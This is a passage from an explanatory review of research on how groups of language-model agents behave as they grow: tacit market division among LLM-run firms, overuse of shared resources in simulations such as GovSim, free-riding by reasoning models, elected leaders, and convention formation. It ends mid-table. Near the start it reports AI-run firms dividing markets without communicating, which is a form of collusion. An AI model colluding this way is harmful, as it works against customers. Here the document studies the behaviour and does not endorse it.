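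Language models can also avoid competition by dividing up markets, which may be more sensitive to the number of firms. *Institutional AI* (2026) tried to replicate an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models specialised in different goods without communicating. In Lee's summary of that experiment, two firms could each sell two goods, and each withdrew from the good that the other could make more cheaply. Two firms can divide two goods in one obvious way, but a third firm would have no good to itself, and the experiment did not test that case.

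The largest market in these experiments had six firms, all running GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-5.2 set prices only in pairs, and Lee's 2026 models only in groups of four. None of these studies varied the number of sellers with a leading current model, so the claim that language models collude less in larger markets still rests mainly on Keppo and colleagues' 40 runs with DeepSeek-R1.

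## What happens when tens or hundreds of agents share a resource?

When the users of a fishery hold back, everybody gains because the fish can breed, but each user is still tempted to take too much. This is a social dilemma like pricing, except that coordination is desirable here, whereas sellers who hold back output do so at their customers' expense. Researchers have tested it with up to 256 agents in one group, far more than in any pricing experiment. Larger groups mostly did worse, partly because each agent has less reason to hold back in a larger group, and partly because agents fail to work out how small their share has become.

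### Why more users take more

Suppose that n users choose how much effort to put into fishing, and that each unit of effort brings in 1 − E, where E is everyone's total effort. This is the quantity-competition market again, with effort in place of output. The total catch is largest when E is 0.5, at 0.25. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, E is n/(n + 1) and the total catch is

$$\frac{n}{(n+1)^2}$$

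The catch falls from 0.22 with two users to 0.08 with ten and 0.01 with a hundred, so a large group that ignores the future destroys almost all the fishery's value.

A shared resource can survive even with many users. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) models decision-makers who each represent a separate population that depends on the same resource. The resource shrinks as the number of populations grows, but in some cases it never runs out. In the fishing example, a cost of effort also prevents depletion. If each unit of effort costs 0.3, nobody gains by adding a unit that brings in less than 0.3, however many users there are.

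### Groups of up to 256 running code written by language models

Asking a language model for a decision in every round becomes expensive with hundreds of agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having each model describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a short program. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half of the prompts asked for a "collective" strategy, or a synonym such as "altruistic", and half for a "selfish" one. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, 9,216 in total.

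All three games last 20 rounds, and each agent chooses in every round whether to cooperate:

- In the public goods game, an agent keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double and everyone shares them equally, so each agent gets 2 if all contribute and 1 if none do.
- In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 if at least half of the group contributes. An agent that does not contribute also keeps 1.
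- In the common-pool game, an agent takes a modest share of a renewable stock or twice as much. If everyone takes the modest share, the stock grows back fully. If everyone takes double, it is gone after one round.

After each round, agents see how many others cooperated but not which ones, so they cannot single out an offender.

Willis and colleagues mixed each model's collective and selfish strategies in every proportion, in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. They measured welfare on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0 percent) to the best (100 percent). In the collective-risk game, welfare fell faster in larger groups when most strategies were selfish. Group size mattered most for Gemini in the common-pool game. Its groups of four did well with any mixture, but its groups of 64 reached only 50 percent even when every strategy was collective. In the same game, Claude's and GPT's collective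 strategies did well at every group size.

The models' strategies were programs that took the number of players as an input, and the same programs played at every group size. A decline therefore shows that rules which work among four agents can fail among 64, but not how a model would respond if it could watch a large group and revise its strategy.

### When users copy whoever earns more

In a second experiment, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and either a collective or a selfish instruction. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in random groups. The user then compared payoffs with one other user and sometimes copied that user's choices, more often if the other had earned more. The researchers ran this for 2,000 generations, 100 times for each game, with groups of 4 and of 64. The averages at the end were as follows:

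| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

With groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games. The 23 percent score in the collective-risk game is below the 24 percent that a group of 64 scores when nobody ever contributes, so it isn't a partial success. The worst outcome in that game is falling one contributor short, because 31 agents then contribute for nothing.

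Small groups partly preserved cooperation in the public goods and common-pool games. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because small groups sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, which then earn enough for others to copy them. If half of all agents are collective, 6 percent of groups of four are entirely collective, compared with practically no groups of 64. But their robustness check gives this explanation little support. When each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, lucky groupings should have mattered less, yet welfare in groups of four barely changed.

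Reciprocity may matter more. Many of the programs cooperate only if enough others cooperated in the last round. In a group of four, one agent's choice changes the share of cooperators that each of the others sees by 33 percentage points. In a group of 64, it changes that share by less than two points, so it will rarely affect what anyone does next.

The rescue also depended on how strongly users responded to payoffs. In the main simulation, a user had a 50 percent chance of copying someone with the same payoff and at most a 73 percent chance of copying someone who earned more. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive, welfare in groups of four fell to 49 percent in the public goods game. It rose to 94 percent in the common-pool game, but only 12 percent of users still used collective strategies. Most had switched to Gemini's selfish strategies, which happen to preserve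 the stock in small groups. Groups of 64 did badly at every level of sensitivity.

### Was it the number of agents or the temptation?

These results do not isolate the effect of group size, because the payoffs change with it. In the public goods game, each contributed unit becomes two, which all n agents share equally. The contributor gets back 2/n, which falls from 0.50 in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64. An agent therefore loses 0.50 on each unit it contributes in the small group and 0.97 in the large one.

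The other two games have a similar problem. In the collective-risk game, a contribution helps only if it brings the group exactly to the threshold. The table below shows how likely this is if each of the other agents contributes half of the time. In the common-pool game, an agent that takes double once shrinks the stock, which reduces its own later harvests. The last column shows how much of the extra gain it loses this way if every agent, including itself, holds back from then on.

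| Agents | Return on own contribution | Chance that a contribution decides the outcome | Share of the gain from overuse that is later lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 38% | 35% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 20% | 7% |
| 64 | 0.03 | 10% | 1.6% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 5% | 0.4% |

In all three games, then, agents in larger groups have less reason to cooperate, and this alone could account for some of the decline.

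*Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* describes 1994 experiments with people in which Isaac, Walker and Arlington Williams held the return on a contribution fixed as groups grew. At a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 came closer to full contribution than groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, group size made no significant difference.

In those experiments, the benefit of full cooperation grew with the group. *Group Size Effect on Cooperation in One-Shot Social Dilemmas II* reports that people cooperate less in larger groups when that benefit stays constant. It stays constant in Willis and colleagues' public goods game, where full cooperation gives each agent 2 whether there are four agents or 256. With these payoffs, people would also be expected to cooperate less in the larger groups.

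*An Explanation of (First Round) Contributions in Public-Good Experiments* may explain both patterns. Drawing on 5,220 participants in groups of up to 100, it argues that people's first contributions depend on how far the return exceeds 1/n, the minimum at which full cooperation is profitable for a group of n people. With a fixed return of 0.3, this margin rises from 0.05 in a group of four to 0.29 in a group of 100. With a return of 2/n, it falls from 0.25 in a group of four to 0.02 in a group of 64.

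However, a tiny return does not always prevent people from cooperating. In *Public good provision by large groups*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019) report experiments with up to 100 people in which a single contribution had almost no effect, yet large groups still provided the public good much as small groups did. The evidence on group size is also less consistent outside these experiments. *Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* cites a meta-analysis covering 18 countries that found no significant effect of group size.

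A small change to the public goods game would separate the effect of group size from the effect of the temptation to defect. Contributing could always lower the agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raise the others' combined payoff by 1.5, split equally among them. With four agents, this is the game Willis and colleagues used. With 64, an agent would still gain 0.5 by defecting, and full cooperation would still raise everyone's payoff from 1 to 2. If welfare still collapsed, a larger temptation to defect could not be the reason. It might well collapse, since Martínez-Martínez and Normann found that people cooperated much less in larger groups even when incentives stayed the same.

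### One hundred agents on one pasture

GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a simulation in which language models share a fishery, a pasture or a river that their factories pollute. In all three, the resource holds up to 100 units. Every round, each agent privately chooses how many whole units to take, and whatever is left doubles, up to 100. The resource collapses if it falls below 5. A full resource can therefore supply 50 units per round indefinitely, or 10 per agent in the usual group of five.

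*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, September 2026) increased the number of agents from 5 to 100 without enlarging the resource. Every agent ran the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with extended reasoning switched off. Unlike in the original GovSim, agents could not communicate. Each was prompted to maximise its own long-run harvest.

Even groups of five agents often failed to sustain the resource. With a standard prompt that asks the model to reason before acting, the resource lasted an average of 27 percent of the 12 rounds. Asking each agent to predict what the others would do raised this only to 32 percent, and the best of six existing methods reached 59 percent. With 50 agents, all six methods failed almost completely.

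In the first round in the pasture, some agents asked for half of the 100 units of grass, reasoning that the other half would grow back to a full pasture. This is correct for a single user, but 100 agents sharing the pasture should take half a unit each. Under four of the six methods, more than a fifth of the 100 agents asked for at least half of the pasture, so their requests alone totaled more than 1,000 units.

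Agents that tried to predict the others tended to make a different mistake. They expected heavy grazing and took as much as they could before the grass was gone. Better arithmetic would not have prevented this, because taking as much as possible is the profitable response if the others are about to strip the pasture. These agents failed because they did not trust the others, so Yuan and colleagues' results show failures of both calculation and strategy.

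A large group also has less room for error. Suppose one agent takes 50 units and everyone else takes a fair share. With five agents, 10 units remain and the pasture can recover, but with 50 agents, one unit remains and the pasture collapses. More agents could also make this mistake. If each does so in 1 percent of rounds, a group of five has a 55 percent chance of getting through 12 rounds without one, compared with 0.2 percent for a group of 50. This may be why two of the six methods failed in large groups even though their agents usually asked for less as the group grew.

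Some of the failures at 100 agents had little to do with the dilemma. One method asked the model to make a prediction about each of the other 99 agents, and the model tried to do so for 92 of them. Nearly half of the method's decisions were lost because the answers ran too long or the program could not read them.

Because the pasture stayed the same size, adding agents also increased scarcity, which can cause conflict even when the number of agents doesn't change. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two deep Q-networks to gather apples and found that they attacked each other more when apples were scarce. Giving 100 agents a pasture of 2,000 units would keep the fair share at 10 and isolate the effect of the number of agents.

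It would also remove an oddity of the rules. Agents can take only whole units, so with 100 agents and 100 units of grass, half should take one unit and half should take nothing. They have no obvious way to decide who takes nothing, but they would not have to agree. If each tossed a coin, they would usually take between 40 and 60 units in total, and the pasture would grow back to at least 80.

### Telling a failure of calculation from a failure of incentive

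An agent may overuse a shared resource because it misjudges what is sustainable or because it gains by taking more than its share. The remedies differ, so it helps to distinguish these causes. One test is to divide the group's total harvest equally among the agents. No agent then gains by taking more than the others, so if they still exhaust the resource, they have miscalculated. Another test is to keep the original payoffs but tell each agent the sustainable total, the number of users and its own share. Agents that still take more are responding to temptation or to distrust of the others. To separate those two motives, researchers could replace the other agents with programs that always take their fair share, and tell the remaining agent that they have done so.

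Yuan and colleagues did not run these tests, but their prompting method offers some evidence. They prompted each agent to work out from the situation whether the group must divide something, and then to take only its share. With five agents, this kept the resource going for 85 percent of the rounds, and in the fishery and the pasture it worked equally well with 20. With 50 agents, those two resources still lasted for more than half of the rounds. The payoffs had not changed, which suggests that the agents' difficulty was in calculating their share. But telling agents to take only their share also tells them to cooperate, so the prompt may have reduced the temptation to take more as well.

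The method's failures are clearer evidence. In games of up to 120 rounds with five agents, half of the pastures had collapsed by round 12. The agents usually divided only the sustainable half of the grass among themselves, but in the round when a pasture collapsed, they divided all of it and left nothing to grow back.

Even small groups of agents can also deplete a resource when preserving it would serve their own aims. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four language-model agents with daytime solar power shared an energy reserve. Each aimed to keep its own electricity on, and a well-kept reserve would have helped, but together they drew the reserve down too far.

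Cooperation can be just as hard to interpret. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had groups of six agents play a collective-risk game. Each agent starts with 40 units and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. The fund must reach 120 units, so each agent's fair share is 20. If it falls short, all the agents lose their remaining units with a known probability. When that probability is below 50 percent, the group does best on average if nobody contributes.

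The researchers included a test in which the risk was zero and contributing could not help anyone. They also ran versions whose prompt said that only the agent's own final payoff mattered. Average contributions per agent were as follows:

| Model | No risk | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
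| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Four of the five models contributed units to prevent a disaster that could not happen. Claude and Gemini stopped when the goal was stated, but they still contributed 20 units when the risk was 10 percent. If they had kept everything, each agent would have ended with 36 units on average instead of 20. A very cautious player might still prefer to contribute, but only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the full share at high risk.

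Miscalculation does not seem to explain this. When Huynh and colleagues asked separately whether contributing or keeping everything paid more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but their contributions hardly changed. The models appear to divide the target equally out of habit, which looks like successful cooperation whenever an equal division is right. The same habit would be useful on a crowded pasture if each agent divided the right total by the right number of agents.

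If agents divide the target exactly among themselves, the group has no margin when one contributes less than its share. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target. When one Qwen agent replaced a Gemini agent, only 11 of 30 groups reached it, mainly because Qwen usually contributed for nine rounds and then skipped the last. A larger group would be more likely to include such an agent.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated users who adopt whichever model earns more, keeping the groups at six but changing the size of the population. In a population of six, Qwen spread most because it contributed less than the others in its group. At a 90 percent risk, groups then reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when the researchers chose models at random. In a population of 30, Gemini, the fair-share model, spread most at moderate and high risk, because payoffs then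 also depended on how well each group did. By contrast, increasing the group size in Willis and colleagues' simulation favoured selfish users.

### Better reasoning can make free-riding worse

Better reasoning could reduce overuse of a shared resource if the overuse comes from miscalculation, but it could also make agents more likely to free-ride. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, agents could join an institution whose members reward or punish one another. Out of 20 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 on average and GPT-4o 13.7. OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed less, with o1-preview averaging 9.2 and o1-mini 5.4. In 69 percent of cases, o1-mini gave a quarter of its tokens or less.

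More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. The average for o3-mini rose from 9.3 at the lowest reasoning setting to 12.6 at the highest, although free-riding also became more common. These models are now old, and the researchers did not vary the number of agents. Still, the results suggest that extended reasoning could both help and hurt cooperation in GovSim. An agent might correctly work out that its share is half a unit, but then take more because one extra unit makes little difference to the pasture.

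### Shared signals and elected leaders

Reinforcement learners also struggle in large groups because each learns while all the others are changing their behaviour. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) simulated fisheries with up to 64 learners. Each saw only its own past effort and earnings, not the fish stock or the number of other fishers. Depletion becomes more likely as such a group grows, partly because a learner can rarely tell whether its own choice or someone else's caused a bad catch.

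The researchers then let all the agents see the same meaningless number, which changed in a repeating cycle, like the day of the week. Agents could learn to fish on some days and rest on others, or to leave the fishery alone on certain days so the stock could recover. Across the environments tested, the shared number raised the agents' total earnings by 258 percent on average and widened the range of conditions in which the fish survived by 46 percent. The rewards for fishing did not change, so the agents must have been held back partly by the lack of a way to coordinate their timing, and not only by temptation.

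Language models can coordinate through an explicit plan. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added elections to GovSim. Before each harvest, four candidates proposed policies, the other agents voted, and everyone saw the winning policy. Across three models, groups with elected leaders survived more than twice as long as groups without leaders and harvested 55 percent more in total.

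The researchers also ran groups of 20 with GPT-4.1. Without a leader, every group took all 100 units in the first round. With truthful prompts, groups with elected leaders survived for an average of 5.6 of the six rounds. This comparison exaggerates how badly large groups organise themselves, because agents could talk only after the harvest. The leaderless groups had destroyed the resource before any agent could suggest a limit, while agents in the groups with elected leaders had already read a policy.

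The content of the policy mattered more than having a leader. Groups of 20 with a permanent "prosocial" leader, who aimed for a high group harvest, survived all six rounds. Groups with an altruistic leader, who would sacrifice its own harvest for the group, lasted 4.5 rounds on average, and those with a competitive leader lasted 1.5. The candidates for leader also had assigned personalities that the ordinary agents lacked, and the altruistic ones took almost nothing, which left more for everyone else. Giving a leaderless group the same written policy would show whether agents need a leader or only need someone to work out each agent's share.

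## How large a population of agents can agree on a convention?

To agree on a convention, agents only have to make the same choice, without the temptation to take too much that they face when sharing a fishery. Language models have agreed on conventions in groups of hundreds, and simulations built from their recorded choices have reached agreement with thousands of agents. Whether a larger population makes agreement harder depends mainly on what each agent sees. Agents that read a list of everyone's opinions can miss a narrow majority when the list is long, and agents that see only a group total tend to overcorrect. Agents that meet in pairs have no comparable difficulty, but large populations of them usually settle on the same convention in every run, which may not be a good one.

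### Following a visible majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025), in *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, studied groups of agents that start evenly split between two meaningless opinions, such as "k" and "z". At each step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asks which opinion it wants to support. The agents have no memory and earn nothing for agreeing.

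In groups of 50, with about ten turns per agent, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. A group of 150 Llama 3 agents also failed to reach full agreement. The researchers then split this group by opinion and restarted each part, repeating the process until the parts no longer divided. One part with 25 agents agreed quickly.

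A single curve describes the choices of nearly all ten models they tested. Let m be the average opinion, counting option A as +1 and option B as −1, so that m is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone supports A. An agent then chooses A with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[\tanh(\beta m) + 1]$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1, and β is the pull of the majority. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and at a very high β it always joins the majority.

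Suppose that 60 percent of the group supports A, which makes m equal to 0.2. With β = 0.5, the next agent chooses A with probability 55 percent, so the majority tends to shrink. With β = 2 the probability is 69 percent, and the majority tends to grow. The dividing line is β = 1. Over a period in which each agent gets one turn on average, m changes by roughly

$$\tanh(\beta m) - m \;\approx\; (\beta - 1)\,m \quad \text{for small } m$$

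so a small majority grows only if β is above 1. It stops growing when tanh(βm) equals m, which happens at a majority of 93 percent for β = 1.5 and 98 percent for β = 2. For a given β, these percentages are the same in a group of any size.

Full agreement is harder because agents occasionally choose the minority opinion even when almost everyone agrees. Near unanimity, the chance of this is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 - \tanh\beta] \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{2\beta}} \;\approx\; e^{-2\beta}$$

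A group of N agents therefore has about N × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. If this number is one or less, the group soon reaches a moment with no dissenters. If it is much larger, all the dissenters would have to switch to the majority's choice at once by chance, and the expected wait for this grows exponentially with N. Setting the number of dissenters to one gives an approximate threshold of β = (ln N)/2. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations in m.

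| Agents | β needed for a lasting majority | β needed for full agreement | Dissenters if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.45 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.91 | 21,000 |

A million agents with β = 2 would count as failing to coordinate, even though 98 percent of them would hold the same opinion and two randomly paired agents would match 96 percent of the time. Many conventions would still work well with 2 percent of agents dissenting, unlike a minimum-effort game.

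The β needed for full agreement rises slowly with group size, doubling between a thousand agents and a million. But for most models, the measured β falls as the group grows. De Marzo and colleagues define a model's critical size as the group size at which its β falls to this threshold. They estimate it at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group they tested. All four models date from 2024, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

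The critical size also grew exponentially with a model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Part of this pattern comes from the formula for the critical size, N = e^(2β), in which each equal step in β multiplies N by the same factor. De Marzo and colleagues add that the best models exceed the human limit of about 200. That limit, known as Dunbar's number, is an estimate of how many personal relationships someone can maintain. Because it does not come from people doing this task, the comparison is weak evidence that the models coordinate better than people.

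### Is the problem reading a long list?

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) measured β again with the same prompt and six models, some of them newer. β fell with group size for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, but stayed at about 1.9 for a DeepSeek model. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified even narrow majorities perfectly at every size tested. Itkin concludes that the DeepSeek model, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 have no critical size.

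A high β in small groups was a poor predictor of whether large groups could form a majority. GPT-4o had a β of about 7, far above DeepSeek's, but Itkin estimates that GPT-4o agents lose the ability to form a majority at a group size of around 900, while DeepSeek agents never lose it.

However, the two studies use different standards. Itkin requires only that β stay above 1, which is enough for a lasting majority, whereas De Marzo and colleagues require every agent to agree. By De Marzo and colleagues' formula, a constant β of 1.9 would give a 97 percent majority in a group of any size, but full agreement only in groups of up to about 45 agents, fewer than the 80 they give for GPT-4o. Which model coordinates better in large groups therefore depends on whether 97 percent is good enough. The different standards also help explain why Itkin's critical size for GPT-4o is 900 rather than 80. Itkin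 acknowledges that the new measurements overstate β in small groups, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

The formula may also underestimate how well large groups keep an established convention. Itkin reports that agents always followed a 75 percent majority, however large the group, and had trouble only with narrower majorities. The curve with β = 1.9 predicts that they would follow a 75 percent majority only 87 percent of the time. If so, a large group that starts near an even split could remain stuck there, while one in which most members already follow a convention could keep it. A population that grew gradually from a small group might preserve a convention that it could not have formed at full size, although neither study tested this.

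Itkin argues that β declines because models lose the ability to recognise a narrow majority in a long list. When Itkin added the exact number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, its β stopped falling. So GPT-4o does follow a narrow majority in a large group if the prompt makes that majority clear.

But the models may be able to read a long list accurately. When De Marzo and colleagues asked them to name the most frequent letter in a sequence, their accuracy depended little on its length. On nearly balanced sequences, GPT-4o was right 83 percent of the time with 51 letters and 76 percent with 501, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 83 to 93 percent. Itkin also found that GPT-4o did no worse in larger groups when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common. These results suggest that some models can count a long list but do not do so when a prompt asks which opinion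 they want to support. Whatever the cause, a platform could remove much of the difficulty by displaying the totals.

### Conventions that form in pairs

Many conventions form without anyone seeing how the whole population behaves. Researchers study this with the naming game, in which agents meet in random pairs and each tries to choose the same name as its partner. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) ran the game with 24 language-model agents, which chose names from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent saw only the results of its own last five meetings and was not told it belonged to a population.

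Populations of all four models settled on a single letter. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by about round 15, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 Llama 3 agents needed a similar number of rounds, but the number of meetings per round grew in proportion to the population.

Population size matters little here because an agent's task does not grow with it. Each prompt contains five past meetings whether there are 24 agents or 200. The agents' early choices were also simple. In a version with two names, Llama 3.1 agents kept their name 99 percent of the time after a match and switched to their partner's name 97 percent of the time after a mismatch. When a name becomes slightly more common, it produces more matches, so more agents keep it and it spreads.

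In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) extended the two-name game to populations of more than a thousand agents. An agent that remembers five meetings can be in only 1,365 situations, so the researchers recorded how likely each of four models was to choose each word in every situation, for 11 pairs of words. They could then use these probabilities to simulate any number of agents without querying the models again.

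The populations nearly always agreed. The main exceptions were large populations of Llama 3.1 agents choosing between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more". Some of these never settled, because agents kept drifting away from a word even after nearly everyone had adopted it. These failures depended on the model and the words, so they do not indicate a general size limit.

Population size had a much clearer effect on which word won. A few lucky early matches can decide the outcome in a small population, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight tendency in the agents' choices decides the winner. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 percent in the smallest populations shown to 100 percent in the largest. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending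 on the model and the words.

A single agent may not show this tendency. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 agents with no memory chose between the letters Q and M almost equally often, but all 40 populations settled on M. The bias appeared in how agents responded to mixed experiences. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 percent of the time. When the letters were reversed, it chose Q only 45 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a weaker collective bias, with 26 of 40 populations settling on M.

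### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. They started with a population in which every agent used the same letter, then added agents that always used the other one. The table shows how many of these committed agents it took to convert the rest.

| Model | Population | Needed to replace M | Needed to replace Q |
|---|---|---|---|
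| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

For comparison, a 2018 experiment with people by Damon Centola and colleagues found a threshold of about 25 percent. Llama 3.1's threshold of zero means that its populations abandoned Q without any outside pressure, even though the first agents to leave lost points. A choice that is an equilibrium in theory can therefore fail to last if the agents do not respond to payoffs as the theory assumes.

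The share of committed agents needed to change a population's convention also depends on population size, but only up to a point. In the simulations in *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), this share rose with population size for some pairs of conventions and fell for others, then levelled off. For one pair of words, a committed group of 3 percent could convert a large population of DeepSeek agents, while the reverse change required more than 63 percent. Even at 3 percent, converting a million agents would take 30,000 committed ones. Moving the population to a third convention first can reduce the total number of committed agents required, but it did so in fewer than a tenth of cases.

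Population size affects conventions much less than it affects cooperation among anonymous players in a social dilemma. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that a small share of players who always defect can destroy such cooperation in a large population. A convention that takes 20 percent committed dissenters to overturn can withstand 1 percent in a population of any size, because nobody gains by imitating the dissenters.

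### When agents see only the group's total

Large groups have more trouble when their members must coordinate on different actions and see only the combined result. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and language models in a guessing game for 2 to 17 players. Each player submits a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns either exactly how far off the total was or only whether it was too high or too low. Players cannot talk or see one another's guesses, but they all want the same result, so no one has a reason to defect.

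The table shows the average number of rounds needed, counting failed games as 15 rounds. The models were prompted to reason step by step.

| Players | Feedback | 2–3 players | 4–7 players | 10–17 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Exact error | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Exact error | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Exact error | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | Exact error | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |
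| People | Too high or too low | 9.3 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Too high or too low | 6.7 | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Too high or too low | 8.1 | 11.6 | 14.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | Too high or too low | 7.2 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Larger groups of both people and models took longer. With exact feedback, people were faster than every model in the largest groups, and Gemini never solved a game at that size. With less informative feedback, small groups of models were faster than people, and DeepSeek kept up with people even in large groups. The models' main weakness was therefore using exact feedback. The results for large groups are less certain because they come from only four sessions.

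Exact feedback is easy to misuse in a group. Suppose that ten players learn that their total is 30 too low. If each adds 30, the total becomes 270 too high. More generally, if each of n players corrects a share k of the error, the next error is

$$\text{new error} = (1 - nk) \times \text{old error}$$

The error shrinks only if k is below 2/n, which is 0.67 with three players but 0.12 with 17. Each player in a larger group must therefore correct less of the error, without knowing how much the others will correct. Averaged across conditions, groups of people corrected about 77 percent of the error in the next round and approached the target gradually. Groups of language models corrected about 139 percent and often jumped past the target and back again.

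The models also changed their guesses too often. Some people kept the same guess for a whole game and let others make the corrections. The share who did so rose from 4 percent in the smallest groups to 19 percent in the largest, which reduced the number of players who had to coordinate. No language-model agent did this, and many changed their guess in nearly every round, even when the total was close to the target. Copies of the same model tended to react alike to the same feedback, so they did not divide into players who moved and players who stayed. Neither mixing different models nor prompting small groups to develop consistent roles helped.

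Training can reduce this excessive switching, so it is not a fixed limit on language models. Maini and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for keeping its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. During training, the probability that it kept its guess rose from almost zero to nearly 100 percent. Groups generally did best with versions from partway through training, because a group can't correct its total if no agent changes its guess. The models in this comparison are also no longer the most capable ones.

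Larger groups can find it easier to agree when agents see one another's choices. In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 agents started with random numbers between 0 and 100 and had to agree on one. Most moved to the group's average. Two agents prompted to be easily persuaded could keep swapping numbers without ever agreeing, but ten such agents often settled where most of them already were. The final number also varied less between runs in groups of eight than in pairs, partly because the average of eight random numbers varies less than the average of two.

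### Agreement on a poor choice

A group can reach complete agreement by following one agent's mistake. In one of the 2023 runs, an agent wrongly concluded that all the others were about to move to 81, so it moved there, and the others gradually followed.

Large populations can also agree on a convention that their members did not initially prefer. In 2025 simulations by Flint and colleagues, single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". Both words earned the same points, so the agents lost nothing, but a developer who had tested only one agent would have predicted the wrong result. Agents running the same model share the same tendencies, so their errors do not cancel out as independent errors tend to in a large crowd. A larger population follows those tendencies more reliably.

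Agreement may have downsides for people who share a group with agents. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. Participants met in random pairs, saw each other's descriptions and received a score for how similar the two descriptions were. The researchers varied how many of the 24 were Qwen agents and measured how similar all the descriptions were at the end.

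| Share of agents | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

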